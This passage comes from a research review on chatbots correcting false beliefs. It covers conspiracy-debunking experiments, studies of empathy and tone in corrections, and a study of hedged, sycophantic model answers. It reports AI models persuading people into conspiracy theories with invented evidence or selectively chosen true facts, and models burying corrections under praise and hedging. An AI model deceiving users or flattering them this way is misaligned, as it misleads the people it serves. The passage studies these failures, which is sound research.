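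The standardized effects overstate these results somewhat, because keeping only people in the upper half of the scale narrows the spread of their ratings and so inflates *d*. A fall of 16.8 points and a *d* of 1.15 imply a standard deviation of about 15 points. In a later study by the same researchers, ratings after the conversation had a standard deviation of about 25 points. Dividing by that would give a *d* of about 0.7, which is still more than four times the average in the meta-analysis.

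People who considered their theory extremely important changed their minds less than others, as the worldview explanation would suggest, but their belief in it still fell by 5.8 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 11.4). Costello and colleagues also used a machine-learning method to estimate the effect for different kinds of participants, and every estimate showed a fall in belief, ranging from 6.6 to 20.5 points.

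In 2026 the journal *Science* warned readers about problems in the article. Phelan wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. The researchers told the journal that a corrected analysis gave results of similar size. Their data record, *Data from* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), has included corrected files since September 2026. It now describes 2,044 believers instead of 2,190, and still reports that belief fell by about 20% and that the effect remained two months later. The figures in the paragraphs above come from the original article, so they may be slightly off. Nyhan told Retraction Watch, in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the result in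 two independent experiments.

### Removing one ingredient at a time

The chatbot did many things at once in these conversations. It wrote long, detailed answers to each person's own reasons, it was friendly, and the researchers had introduced it as neutral. *Just the Facts* tested which of these features mattered by changing them one at a time. Its first experiment had 1,290 believers, who started with an average rating of 82 and talked to GPT-4:

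| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points out of 100) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard version | 10.9 | 8.7 to 13.1 |
| Model's task was to inform, not persuade | 11.6 | 7.9 to 15.3 |
| Model kept its answers short | 13.8 | 9.6 to 18.1 |
| Participants expected a debate | 11.9 | 8.0 to 15.7 |
| Participants knew the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 | 5.7 to 12.5 |
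| Model used no facts or reasoning | 3.8 | 1.4 to 6.3 |

Only the last version did clearly worse than the standard one. In that version, the researchers barred the model from using evidence, reasoning or alternative explanations, though it still had to make clear that it thought the theory was false. It mostly used stories, analogies and emotional appeals instead. In 91% of these conversations, its first message acknowledged the emotions behind the belief and asked the participant to think about the people affected, such as the victims and first responders of 9/11.

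This is the closest the experiment came to a correction that relies on sympathy alone, and the 3.8 points may overstate its effect because the first experiment had no control group. In the second, people who chatted about an unrelated topic lowered their ratings by 1.4 points, so a kind conversation that called the theory false without saying why may have lowered ratings by only two or three points.

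The debate version is a useful test of the worldview explanation, since announcing a debate ought to provoke people to argue back. Belief fell about as much as in the standard version. However, the participants had signed up for a paid study, and a model that announces a debate may still be polite throughout, so the result is weak evidence of how people respond to insults.

Two other versions checked whether the measure of belief had exaggerated the effect. The statement participants rated often included their own evidence, so a lower rating could have meant only that they had given up one detail. When the researchers left that evidence out, belief fell by 13.3 points. Participants had also explained their belief just before rating it, which might have changed the first rating. Among those who rated it before elaborating on their evidence, belief fell by 10.3 points.

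The experiment could easily have missed smaller differences. Each comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 6 to 7 points, which is more than half the standard effect. If knowing about the AI's aim had reduced the effect by a third, for example, the researchers would probably have missed it. They can be more confident that each version except the one without facts kept at least half of the standard effect, since their statistical model gave this a probability of 97% or higher.

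### One message instead of a conversation

A second experiment, with 903 believers and the newer model GPT-5.2, tested whether a conversation is necessary. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the standard three-round conversation and by 11.8 points among participants who read a single message written in response to their reasons. After adjusting for the change in the control group, the message had an estimated 79% of the conversation's effect. The interval for that estimate is 58% to 101%, so the extra rounds may have added a lot or nothing.

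This is encouraging for a chatbot that usually gets one chance to answer a remark about flu shots. But the model had more information than such a remark would normally provide, because participants had already written down what they believed and why. A user who says only that the shot gives people flu might be thinking of a fever they had last year or something a relative told them. The chatbot could ask for the reason or address the most likely one first.

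People also differed less than one might expect in how much their beliefs changed. Among participants who said most of their friends and family shared their belief, the conversation still lowered it by 7.3 points more than an unrelated chat did. *Just the Facts* pooled this experiment with the two from 2024 and found that the effect grew by about 2 points with each step on a seven-point scale of trust in AI, but was still almost 11 points among people with fairly low trust. The effect was smaller among those who had found earlier counterarguments weak. They may have been harder to persuade in general, or the AI may have repeated arguments they had already rejected.

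### What the AI wrote

To find out what the more persuasive messages had in common, the researchers had another model, GPT-4o, rate the first message of each conversation on 16 strategies, such as citing experts or telling a story. They grouped strategies that tended to occur together into five families. Then they estimated how much further belief fell when a message scored one standard deviation higher on one family, with the version of the conversation and the other four families held constant:

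| Family of strategies | Extra fall in belief (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence and rebuttal | 4.85 | 2.29 to 7.25 |
| Sources and experts | 3.24 | 1.39 to 5.20 |
| Rapport and common ground | −0.11 | −2.19 to 1.86 |
| Stories and analogies | −1.09 | −2.85 to 0.78 |
| Harms and empathy | −0.83 | −2.61 to 0.92 |

This analysis is correlational, unlike the comparison of versions. The model may have found more evidence to present against theories that were easier to refute, so the larger drops in belief may be partly due to the theories themselves. The same could be true of the citations.

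The results for rapport are more convincing because the experiment unintentionally varied it. When the researchers told the model only to inform people, it scored 1.42 standard deviations lower on rapport than in the standard version, but about the same on evidence. When it gave short answers, it also mostly kept the evidence and dropped the pleasantries. Neither change detectably weakened the correction. In the version without facts, rapport stayed at its usual level, but most of the correction's effect disappeared.

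Rapport could still help a little. At the top of the interval in the table, losing 1.42 standard deviations of rapport would reduce the correction's effect by about 2.6 points (1.42 × 1.86), too little for the experiment to detect reliably. The researchers never told the model to be warmer than usual, so they didn't test whether extra warmth would help. Other experiments have deliberately increased warmth.

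"Evidence" also covers several things here. The ban on facts removed specific details, sources, logical arguments and alternative explanations together, and the model used stories instead. Any of these changes could account for part of the loss. Of the 16 strategies, alternative explanations had the strongest link to the evidence family, which fits the older finding that corrections work better when they replace the explanation they take away. But the experiment can't separate the effect of alternative explanations from the effect of the facts themselves.

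Whether a correction includes evidence seems to matter more than how much it includes. The short version contained about half as many words as the standard one and 18 factual claims per conversation instead of 26. Many of the claims were small and concrete. Someone who doubted the moon landings might read that the Apollo flag had a horizontal rod along its top edge, which explains why it stood out without wind. Conversations without facts contained fewer than one such specific claim on average, compared with about 13 in the others.

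Participants gave much the same explanation. Those who had changed their minds mostly mentioned facts and logic that answered their own points, and few mentioned the AI's expertise. Those who had not changed their minds often complained that the AI's answers lacked depth or evidence, or that it was biased. People aren't always right about what persuaded them, so these accounts are only weak support, but they don't suggest that friendliness played a hidden role.

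### Other messengers and other beliefs

In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found that belief fell by a comparable amount whether the 955 participants thought they were talking to an AI or a human expert. The participants held either a conspiracy belief or another poorly supported belief, according to an earlier version of the paper, *AI reduces conspiracy beliefs even when presented as a human expert*. The result suggests that the AI's persuasiveness didn't depend on people thinking a machine would be objective. A human who could produce the same evidence as quickly might do as well, though few people know enough about every theory a stranger might bring up. The accuracy of the evidence may also matter. Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* reports that a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the claims evaluated from GPT-4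 Turbo in the 2024 study as true and the rest as misleading.

Similar conversations have worked on beliefs closely tied to identity. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, recruited 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Some talked to an AI that fact-checked their claims, while others read a simple statement that their theory was incorrect. The conversations reduced confidence in the theory more than the statement did, so a chatbot that rejects a claim should also explain why. One version of the AI tailored its information to each person and another tailored its arguments to their values, but the results did not differ significantly. Both versions checked the facts, so the experiment didn't test whether appeals to values could replace evidence.

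*Short dialogues with AI reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories* reports an experiment with 1,224 believers in which a conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet substantially reduced belief compared with two control groups. The conversation also improved attitudes toward Jews among participants whose attitudes had been unfavorable. *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* (Uko, 2026) reports that chatbots can counter conspiracy theories while they are still emerging. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* tested this with 789 Americans in the days after the July 2024 attempt on Donald Trump's life.

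*Just the Facts* cites two 2025 studies which found that evidence matters just as much in politics. Lin and colleagues studied AI canvassers during the Canadian national and Polish presidential elections, and found that the canvassers were much less persuasive without factual claims. Hackenburg and colleagues compared ways of instructing an AI to persuade people about British political issues, and found that telling it to use a lot of facts and evidence worked best. Choosing a candidate or a policy is different from giving up a false belief, though. The studies support the idea that factual claims persuade people, but not that such claims always leave people better informed.

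### Psychology myths and a textbook

Most of these studies were run by teams that included Costello, Pennycook or Rand, and often all three, so results from other teams deserve extra attention. In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, Corbett and Tangen (2025) adapted the procedure for myths about psychology, such as the claim that we use only 10% of our brains. They recruited 375 adults from an online research site, had each person rate 16 myths, and targeted the one that person believed most strongly. Some people discussed that myth with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, some read a textbook-style passage of similar length, and the rest chatted with the model about something else.

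Among people who completed every follow-up, average belief in the chosen myth changed as follows:

| | Before | Right after | 10 days later | 2 months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation about the myth | 91 | 52 | 50 | 57 |
| Textbook passage | 93 | 62 | 64 | 66 |
| Unrelated conversation | 89 | 85 | 78 | 75 |

The control group's average rating fell by 14 points in two months, even though nobody had corrected them. Much of this fall was probably regression to the mean, because the researchers had selected each person's highest rating. A simple before-and-after comparison would therefore overstate the lasting effect of the AI conversation, giving a fall of 34 points when the difference from the control group was about 20.

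The conversation's advantage over the textbook barely shrank, from 9.9 points right after the session to 9.4 points two months later, based on unrounded averages. Corbett and Tangen conclude that the advantage had diminished by two months because the difference was no longer statistically significant. But fewer people were left in the study by then, and the confidence interval ran from a small advantage for the textbook to a 17-point advantage for the conversation. The data are compatible with either a lasting advantage or one that had disappeared.

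The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of conversation. The textbook passages addressed the myths indirectly, through general scientific explanations, while the model directly challenged the participant's belief and reasons. Some of the model's advantage may have come from explicit refutation, which the facts-only flu flyer also lacked. Engagement alone wasn't enough to change people's beliefs. People who talked to the AI about something else rated their engagement at 82 out of 100, compared with 85 for those who discussed the myth, but their belief in the myth hardly changed during the session.

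### Talking people into conspiracy theories

These conversations persuade people with facts and arguments, so an AI might do equally well with false or misleading ones. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against it. The first of their four experiments had 1,092 participants and used a version of GPT-4o that had its safeguards removed and was allowed to invent evidence.

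Belief in the theory fell by 12.1 points when the AI argued against it and rose by 13.6 when the AI argued for it. The difference in size wasn't significant, and the standard version of GPT-4o produced nearly the same result. An AI's persuasiveness therefore doesn't by itself depend on whether its claims are true, so a large change in belief isn't evidence that the belief became more accurate.

The participants' opinions of the AI were also a poor guide, because a developer who relied on them would have preferred the misleading conversations. When the AI promoted the theory, people rated its arguments as stronger, said they had learned more new information, and found it more collaborative. Trust in AI rose in both groups, but more in the group that the AI had misled.

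The arguments against the theories moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, while the arguments in favor moved 7% that far. The AI seems to have persuaded many people that a theory might have some truth to it, and a smaller number to abandon one almost entirely. Correcting people also had a larger effect than arguing for the theories on what they said they would post on social media, perhaps because people are more careful about claims they make in public.

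After the AI had argued for a theory, participants read a warning that it might have used false information. They then talked to a second AI, which had the transcript of the first conversation and rebutted its false claims one by one. Belief dropped by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. This is the opposite of backfire, but the conditions were unusually favorable. The belief was only minutes old, and participants had just learned that its source may have deceived them. Someone who heard the flu myth from a friend years ago has held the belief for much longer and has had no warning about its source.

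### Holding a persuasive AI to the truth

In a third experiment, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Its arguments for conspiracy theories then raised belief by 4.6 points, while its arguments against them still lowered belief by 11.0. The increase in belief was smaller than before partly because the model failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to, and often argued against it instead. Even when it did argue for the theory, it raised belief by only 64% as much as it had earlier.

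The fourth experiment tested newer models and again allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theories, so belief fell by 14 points. OpenAI had evidently built a model that resisted this kind of request, but the other three results show that capable models don't do so automatically.

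A rule against false statements would not fully prevent an AI from misleading people. In the experiment with the standard GPT-4o, the quarter of misleading conversations with the most accurate claims still raised belief by 11.5 points. An AI can mislead by choosing suggestive true statements and omitting the context. For example, it could tell someone worried about flu vaccines about the nasal spray's reported side effects but leave out that the virus in the shot is dead. That answer would probably strengthen the myth, even though every statement in it was true.

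## Whether courtesy and empathy help a correction

*Just the Facts* found that the AI corrected people about as well when it dropped most of its pleasantries, but it did not test making the AI warmer than usual. Other researchers have added courtesy or sympathy to corrections, mostly with human correctors. Some have also made corrections ruder to see whether that made them less effective.

### Why respect might help

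The best argument for gentleness comes from self-affirmation theory, which the psychologist Claude Steele set out in 1988. Steele proposed that people need to see themselves as good and capable, and that they resist information that threatens this view. Suppose a user who believes the flu shot can cause flu has refused it for ten years and talked their parents out of it too. Accepting a correction would mean admitting that they gave their parents bad advice, and finding fault with the correction may be less painful. But in Steele's account, people find it easier to admit a mistake when they have just thought about something else they value in themselves. A chatbot that treats the user as a sensible person might have a similar effect.

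This argument doesn't depend on the backfire effect, since defensiveness could weaken a correction without reversing it. A more practical argument is that a user who feels insulted may close the chat before reaching the evidence.

Both arguments support a civil tone and some acknowledgment of the user's feelings or reasons, but not endorsement of the false claim. *Report on Experiments to develop empathetic refutational interview* (Holford, 2022) gives the example of a doctor who agrees that some medicines are overprescribed without agreeing that vaccines are.

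A courteous correction can easily seem to confirm the false belief. *A field test of empathetic refutational and motivational interviewing* (Fasce, Mustață and colleagues, 2025) quotes a Romanian doctor who had just learned a gentler way of talking to patients. The doctor now never contradicts them and always says "Yes, it's true" before offering another view. A patient who had just said that the flu shot causes flu could reasonably think the doctor had confirmed it.

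### Affirming people before correcting them

Researchers can test Steele's theory without adding kind words to the correction. If people reject facts to protect their self-worth, boosting it beforehand should make them more receptive. *The roles of information deficits and identity threat* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2017) reports three experiments that tested this.

The first experiment, in October 2008, was about the extra troops the US had sent to Iraq, after which insurgent attacks fell sharply. Nyhan and Reifler randomly assigned 1,000 Americans either to write about a time when a value important to them had made them feel good about themselves or to list what they had recently eaten and drunk. Separately, they randomly chose who would see a graph of the fall in attacks.

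People who wanted to withdraw from Iraq had the most reason to dislike this news. The researchers estimated how many of them would say that attacks had risen or stayed the same:

| | No graph | Graph |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote about food | 56% | 33% |
| Wrote about an important value | 40% | 38% |

The writing exercise seems to have made some people more willing to acknowledge a fact they had perhaps already heard. But it didn't make the graph more convincing, and gentleness would need to make evidence more convincing to help a correction.

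The second experiment, in 2011, used a graph of job growth under President Obama. The graph again reduced false answers, and adding the exercise didn't reduce them further. Without the graph, the exercise reduced false answers from 93% to 69% among people who disapproved of Obama's handling of the economy and considered it the country's most important issue. Nyhan and Reifler looked at this narrower group only after finding no effect among disapprovers as a whole, so the result could easily be due to chance.

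The third experiment, which tested Republicans' beliefs about global temperatures, offers the only hint that affirmation can help a correction. Among strong Republicans, 50% of those who got neither the affirmation exercise nor any information called global warming just a theory, compared with 48% of those who saw only a temperature graph and 33% of those who got both. But the difference between the graph's effects with and without the exercise wasn't quite significant, and among other Republicans the exercise tended to make the graph less effective. The form of the evidence mattered more. On the narrower question of whether temperatures had risen, the graph alone cut false answers from 35% to 12% among strong Republicans and from 49% to 10% among the others, while a paragraph with equivalent information had no significant effect.

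In 2022 Lyons, Farhart and colleagues, in *Self-Affirmation and Identity-Driven Political Behavior*, combined these three experiments with eight others, five of them unpublished. They put every outcome on a scale from 0 to 1 and estimated how much more affirmation helped people whose identity was under threat than it helped everyone else. The estimate was 0.00, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.011 to 0.006, so any extra help was probably no more than about a hundredth of the scale. The average is only a rough guide to corrections, because the studies measured outcomes as different as conspiracy beliefs and dislike of the other party, and five of the eleven gave people no new information.

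Affirmation has done no better with vaccines. *A self-affirmation exercise does not improve intentions to vaccinate* followed up the earlier finding that correcting the autism myth made some reluctant parents less inclined to vaccinate. In one of its experiments, parents with relatively negative attitudes to vaccines scored 3.06 on intention to vaccinate after the exercise and 3.78 without it. The exercise's effect on these parents didn't differ significantly from its effect on other parents (*p* = .106), but nothing in the result suggests that the exercise helped.

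These experiments weaken the main theoretical reason for expecting a kind answer to work. They don't rule out that it does, because writing about one's values is not much like hearing a chatbot say that a worry is understandable.

### Polite, sympathetic and rude corrections

In *Do the right thing*, Bode, Vraga and Tully (2020) varied the tone of the correction. They showed 610 people a simulated Twitter feed in which someone had posted that pasteurizing milk kills its nutrients. Some participants saw the post without replies, while the rest saw two users reply that pasteurization doesn't affect the nutrients and link to US health agencies.

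The neutral replies gave only the facts. In the sympathetic version, the first reply began "I know it can be super confusing, but this isn't true." The rude version told the poster not to be stupid and called them an idiot. Participants then rated their belief that raw milk is more nutritious, and how uncivil the replies were, both from 1 to 7:

| Replies to the post | Belief in the false claim | How uncivil the replies seemed |
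|---|---|---|
| None | 4.22 | |
| Neutral | 3.11 | 2.81 |
| Sympathetic | 3.31 | 2.57 |
| Rude | 3.15 | 4.08 |

All three corrections worked, and the differences in belief between them weren't significant. The sympathetic version was, if anything, the least effective. A drawback of the rude replies was that people who saw them rated the original post as more uncivil than people who saw the same post alone (3.55 against 3.05).

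Schmid and Werner (2023), in *Hostility has a trivial effect on persuasiveness of rebutting science denialism*, found much the same on more contentious subjects. In four experiments with 3,226 Americans, hostility in online arguments about vaccination and genetically modified food had trivial to small effects on how persuasive each side was. Martel, Mosleh and Rand (2020), in *You're definitely wrong, maybe*, also found that the style of a correction made very little difference.

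The participants in Bode's experiment, however, were onlookers. They had not been insulted themselves, and few people tie much of their identity to their views on milk. Bode and colleagues suggest that a sympathetic reply may be easier to accept for the person who made the mistake, and that tone may matter more on emotional or partisan issues. A chatbot user is nearly always the person being corrected, and the vitriolic GPT-3 arguments that hardened people's attitudes were aimed at the readers' own deepest positions. The milk experiment therefore doesn't show that a chatbot can safely insult its users. It gives better evidence on whether a correction should be neutral or sympathetic, which is the choice a developer is likely to face.

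### Empathy from a doctor

The empathetic refutational interview is a method for doctors whose patients believe something false about vaccines. The doctor asks about the patient's concerns, affirms whatever is reasonable in them, explains why the belief is wrong, and then gives facts about the vaccine. The case for chatbots that correct people gently depends on evidence about methods like this one, which combine acknowledgment with correction.

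In Holford's experiments, participants read exchanges between a fictional patient, Tom, and a Dr Jones. *Empathetic Refutational Interview Supplement*, which accompanies the published article, reports an early experiment in which 1,100 people rated how compelling the doctor's reply was. The reply was either an empathetic refutation or a bare assertion, such as a statement that the doctor knows the vaccines are safe and effective. The empathetic refutation averaged 5.18 out of 7, compared with 3.72 for the bare assertion. But only the empathetic reply gave reasons, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the empathy from the effect of the reasons. Support for Tom's anti-vaccine argument was almost the same in both cases, at 3.45 with the empathetic reply and 3.42 with the bare assertion.

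A later experiment, with 700 Americans who did not view Covid-19 vaccines positively, added the missing comparison. Each participant saw Tom make the two arguments that the participant supported most. In one example, Tom says that the medical authorities now recommend vaccines for every minor illness. The direct Dr Jones answers "That's not true" and explains that nobody can know in advance how badly a disease will affect them. The empathetic Dr Jones says it's understandable not to automatically trust that vaccines are necessary, agrees that doctors don't want to overuse medicine, and then gives the same explanation.

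| Rating | Minimal reply | Direct refutation | Empathetic refutation | *p*, direct against empathetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for the reply (1 to 7) | 3.05 | 3.19 | 3.83 | .013 |
| How compelling it was (1 to 7) | 2.72 | 3.68 | 4.13 | .144 |
| Openness to hearing more (1 to 7) | 3.79 | 3.81 | 4.16 | .627 |
| Trust in the doctor (1 to 5) | 2.56 | 2.84 | 3.03 | .570 |

The *p*-values account for participants' earlier views. Empathy clearly increased support for the reply. The other ratings were also higher, but not significantly. In a later summary of these experiments, Fasce and colleagues said that empathy produced more trust and openness than a refutation without it, but the results don't establish this.

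The doctor's manner made little difference to people's views on vaccines. Willingness to vaccinate rose by 0.13 points on a 7-point scale with the empathetic refutation and by 0.09 with the direct one (*p* = .417). It rose by 0.15 in a third group, which read only a minimal reply before the vaccine leaflet that all three groups received. Support for the anti-vaccine arguments also fell by similar amounts after the two refutations (*p* = .733).

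The direct and empathetic versions differed in more than tone. To write the direct version, the researchers replaced the sympathetic opening with "That's not true" and made the language colder. The empathetic version in this example contains no outright statement that Tom is wrong. If explicit refutation and sympathy both help a correction, the two effects could have canceled out. A reply with both might have worked better than either version, and a chatbot could easily write one.

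Other research has found the same gap between liking a correction and changing one's mind. *Effects of debunking interventions on endorsement of alternative medicine* describes an experiment in Peru on "egg cleanse", a popular folk remedy. Debunking made participants agree less with people's reasons for using the remedy, whether or not the researchers had tailored the message to the reader. Participants' belief that it works and their willingness to use it were harder to change.

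### The method in real consultations

Reading about Tom is a weak substitute for talking to a doctor, so Fasce and colleagues trained some of 30 Romanian family doctors in the empathetic refutational interview and others in motivational interviewing, which draws out a patient's own reasons for change and doesn't include refutation. A third group had no training. The doctors then talked to 334 hesitant patients about flu or HPV vaccines.

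Willingness to get vaccinated rose by 1.79 points among patients of doctors trained in the empathetic method and by 0.43 among patients of untrained doctors. But the trained doctors' patients started out much less willing (4.20 against 5.39), so regression to the mean would make their willingness rise more whatever the doctors said. After the researchers adjusted for this and for differences between doctors, the trained group's advantage in willingness was smaller but still significant (*p* = .023), while its advantage in attitudes to vaccines was not significant (*p* = .123). Patients were no more satisfied with trained doctors than with untrained ones.

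Motivational interviewing did best on the outcome closest to actual vaccination. Its patients were 34 percentage points more likely to report booking an appointment than patients of the untrained group. The difference for the empathetic method was 28 points, which narrowly missed statistical significance.

These results are encouraging and concern behavior that matters. But doctors who learned the empathetic method also became more confident about answering anti-vaccine arguments, so they differed from untrained doctors in more than empathy. The researchers also didn't ask patients about particular myths, so a patient might have booked a flu shot while still half believing that it causes flu.

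### Listening to people who disagree

Two other lines of research are often cited in favor of gentleness, but neither is mainly about false beliefs. Michael Yeomans, Julia Minson and colleagues (2020) studied "conversational receptiveness," or wording that shows a willingness to engage with an opposing view. Receptive speakers acknowledge what the other person has said and point out where they agree. In *Cooling heated discourse* (2023), Minson, Hagmann and Luo report that such wording leads people to think better of each other and makes them more willing to talk. Those outcomes are worthwhile for a chatbot whose developers want users to ask again, but they aren't changes in belief. Receptive wording also tends to include hedges, so a chatbot that copied all of it could sound unsure whether the myth is false.

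The strongest evidence for listening comes from deep canvassing, in which campaigners knock on doors, ask people about their views without judging them, and exchange personal stories. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2020) tested it in three field experiments with 6,869 voters on attitudes toward unauthorized immigrants and transgender people. In the first, conversations that used only arguments had no effect. Adding the nonjudgmental exchange of stories reduced hostile attitudes for at least four months. The effect was small (*d* = 0.08), but such attitudes are hard to change.

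Almost the reverse happened with conspiracy theories, where an AI that relied on stories and sympathy did much worse than one that used facts. The likely reason is that someone who is hostile to immigrants may not hold any particular false belief for evidence to refute, whereas someone who thinks the flu shot causes flu does.

### When people hardened against a chatbot

*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) seems to show what happens when an AI doesn't respect people's values. In the experiment, 336 Americans discussed defense spending with one of three chatbots. One argued for lower spending, one argued for higher spending, and one stayed neutral. Participants rated how much they wanted spending to fall or rise, on an 8-point scale, before and after the conversation.

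Wise and colleagues report that a third of conservatives resisted the chatbot that argued for cuts, and that over half of liberals resisted the one that argued for increases. They suggest that backfire may be less rare in conversations about values than in factual corrections. The neutral chatbot, which pushed nobody in either direction, provides a useful check:

| Group and chatbot | Moved away from the chatbot's position | Same answer | Moved toward it |
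|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives, argued for cuts | 34% | 43% | 23% |
| Conservatives, neutral | 26% wanted more | 57% | 17% wanted less |
| Liberals, argued for increases | 11% | 52% | 37% |
| Liberals, neutral | 13% wanted less | 74% | 13% wanted more |

The liberals who "resisted" mostly gave the same answer twice. After the chatbot argued for higher spending, liberals were nearly three times as likely to want higher spending as after a neutral conversation, and slightly less likely to want lower spending. Among conservatives, 12 of 35 moved away from the chatbot's position when it argued for cuts, and 9 of 35 moved the same way after a neutral conversation. That difference is well within chance (95% confidence interval about −13 to 30 percentage points).

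Even a clear result wouldn't have shown that a factual correction failed. How much to spend on defense is a preference, and no chatbot told participants that something they believed was false. Wise and colleagues say they didn't test corrections. It's also unclear whether they tested opposing values, since they instructed both persuasive chatbots to appeal to fiscal conservatism. A conservative could have rejected the argument for cuts without objecting to the values it appealed to.

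### What courtesy can do for an answer about flu shots

The experiments that varied courtesy most cleanly used Twitter replies and a fictional doctor, so they don't show how a chatbot's warmth affects its users. Users may also interpret warmth differently when it comes from a machine. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) looked at transcripts from the 2024 conspiracy experiments to see why some people weren't persuaded. Some thought the chatbot was naive. "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker," one wrote. These comments are a reason not to assume that more warmth always helps, though they can't show that a cooler tone would have worked better. Wardle and colleagues also point out that most experiments on AI persuasion don't measure people's trust in the system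 beforehand.

Polite or sympathetic corrections have not reliably reduced belief in false claims more than plain corrections with the same facts, but they have not done detectable harm either. Acknowledging people's reasons does make them approve more of the reply, and the doctors' training suggests that a longer, empathetic conversation may make people more willing to get vaccinated.

A chatbot can acknowledge a user's worry about the flu shot simply because that is considerate. It still has to refute the myth and explain why it is false, because there is good evidence that this part changes beliefs.

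## How hedging and praise obscure a correction

An answer can contain a true correction and still leave readers thinking that the chatbot agreed with them. This can happen when the chatbot qualifies the correction until it sounds like a minor reservation, puts it after a compliment, or buries it in a long answer about something else. These readers haven't noticed the correction, whereas the worldview explanation assumes that they are resisting it.

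*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examines how often AI models write such answers and how readers interpret them. The researchers turned the wrong options from multiple-choice exam questions into false statements, 537 each in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. They gave the statements to Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.5 and five open models.

In some requests, the user only asked whether the statement was true. In the others, a student preparing for an exam asked for search terms related to the statement, or a professor asked for academic papers about it. Many of these requests also gave a source for the statement, such as a textbook, a friend or the professor's own research. People often bring up false beliefs indirectly like this. For example, a user might ask how long before a vacation to get a flu shot so that they have time to recover from the flu it causes, without asking whether it causes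 flu.

### Labeling an answer phrase by phrase

Earlier studies of sycophancy usually gave each answer a single label, such as "corrects the user" or "agrees". These researchers labeled individual phrases instead:

| Label | What the phrase does | Example from the study |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit refutation | Says directly that the statement is false or needs correcting | "is false" |
| Indirect pushback | Qualifies the statement, offers an alternative or contrasts it with other views | "is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification" |
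| Praise | Compliments the statement | "excellent and insightful" |
| Confirmation | Treats the statement as true, at least partly or in some contexts | "validates your finding" |

Suppose a student says their textbook teaches that flu shots can cause flu, and asks for search terms. This answer is invented, but its phrases follow the study's instructions for labeling:

> This is an important point, and the many reports of fever after vaccination support what your textbook says. However, the idea that the shot causes flu may be an oversimplification. Good search terms include "inactivated influenza vaccine" and "vaccine side effects".

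| Phrase | Label |
|---|---|
| "an important point" | Praise |
| "support what your textbook says" | Confirmation |
| "However" | Indirect pushback |
| "may be an oversimplification" | Indirect pushback |
| "inactivated influenza vaccine" | None |

The researchers left the last phrase unlabeled because they counted only wording an ordinary reader would recognize as agreement or disagreement. "Inactivated" means the virus is dead, which is why the textbook is wrong, but a student who doesn't know the word will miss this. A test that checked only for pushback would pass this answer, even though the answer never says the statement is false.

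The researchers used another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, to label the answers, and compared its labels with those of native speakers on 1,000 lines. The labels matched fairly well overall but least well on indirect pushback, so the figures for hedging are less certain than those for praise.

### What the models wrote

The models challenged the statement less when the student or professor wanted search terms or papers than when the user asked directly whether it was true. So they often failed to mention an error they could have identified. They also challenged statements from a textbook less than statements from a friend.

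Across all seven models and five languages, 65.3% of the answers to students and professors pushed back in some way. Typically, fewer than half of those explicitly refuted the false statement, which suggests that at most about a third of all the answers did. In Hindi, Chinese and Yoruba, most of the answers that pushed back did so only indirectly.

Models combined pushback with affirmation in 29.4% of the answers, or about 45% of those that contained any pushback. Gemini 2.5 Pro combined the two in 60.1% of its answers. Most models tended to put the affirmation first, and did so more often for students and professors than for users who asked directly.

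The answers were also long, averaging about 47 lines, and only two or three of those lines contained the pushback. A student looking for search terms could easily skip them.

### What readers concluded

To test whether readers noticed, the researchers recruited 300 people online, 100 each for English, German and Chinese. Participants read five false statements and rated the accuracy of each from 1 to 5. They then read a model's answer to a student who had asked for search terms, picked the three best terms, and rated the statement again. Picking search terms gave them a reason to read the answer without revealing that the study was about corrections.

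The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four kinds of answer: explicit refutation without affirmation, indirect pushback without affirmation, affirmation followed by indirect pushback, or affirmation alone. Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutation reliably lowered the ratings. These are the shares of ratings that called the false statement somewhat or very inaccurate after the answer:

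| | Explicit refutation | Indirect pushback only |
|---|---|---|
| English speakers | 46.7% | 28.7% |
| German speakers | 43.8% | 28.6% |

The gap among English speakers is 18 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 6 to 30 points. The real uncertainty is greater, because this interval treats each rating as coming from a different person, when the roughly 25 people in each group gave five ratings each. But the German results show much the same gap with different statements.

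The wording may not explain all of the difference. The researchers used answers that the models had written, and chose ones with several refuting phrases for the explicit group. Answers in the indirect group had pushback in at most two lines, so readers of the explicit refutations had more chances to notice the disagreement. In more than half of their ratings, those readers still didn't call the statement inaccurate.

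The experiment also had no group that read answers with both praise and an explicit refutation, because the models rarely wrote them. Its results therefore aren't evidence against civilly but clearly telling users they are wrong.

All the statements were about academic subjects such as astronomy, statistics and medicine. Few people's identities depend on a fact about statistics, so defensiveness probably doesn't explain why the indirect answers failed. The results could differ in either direction for politically disputed claims. People might resent a blunt refutation more, or they might take a phrase such as "some experts disagree" as a sign that their side has a case.

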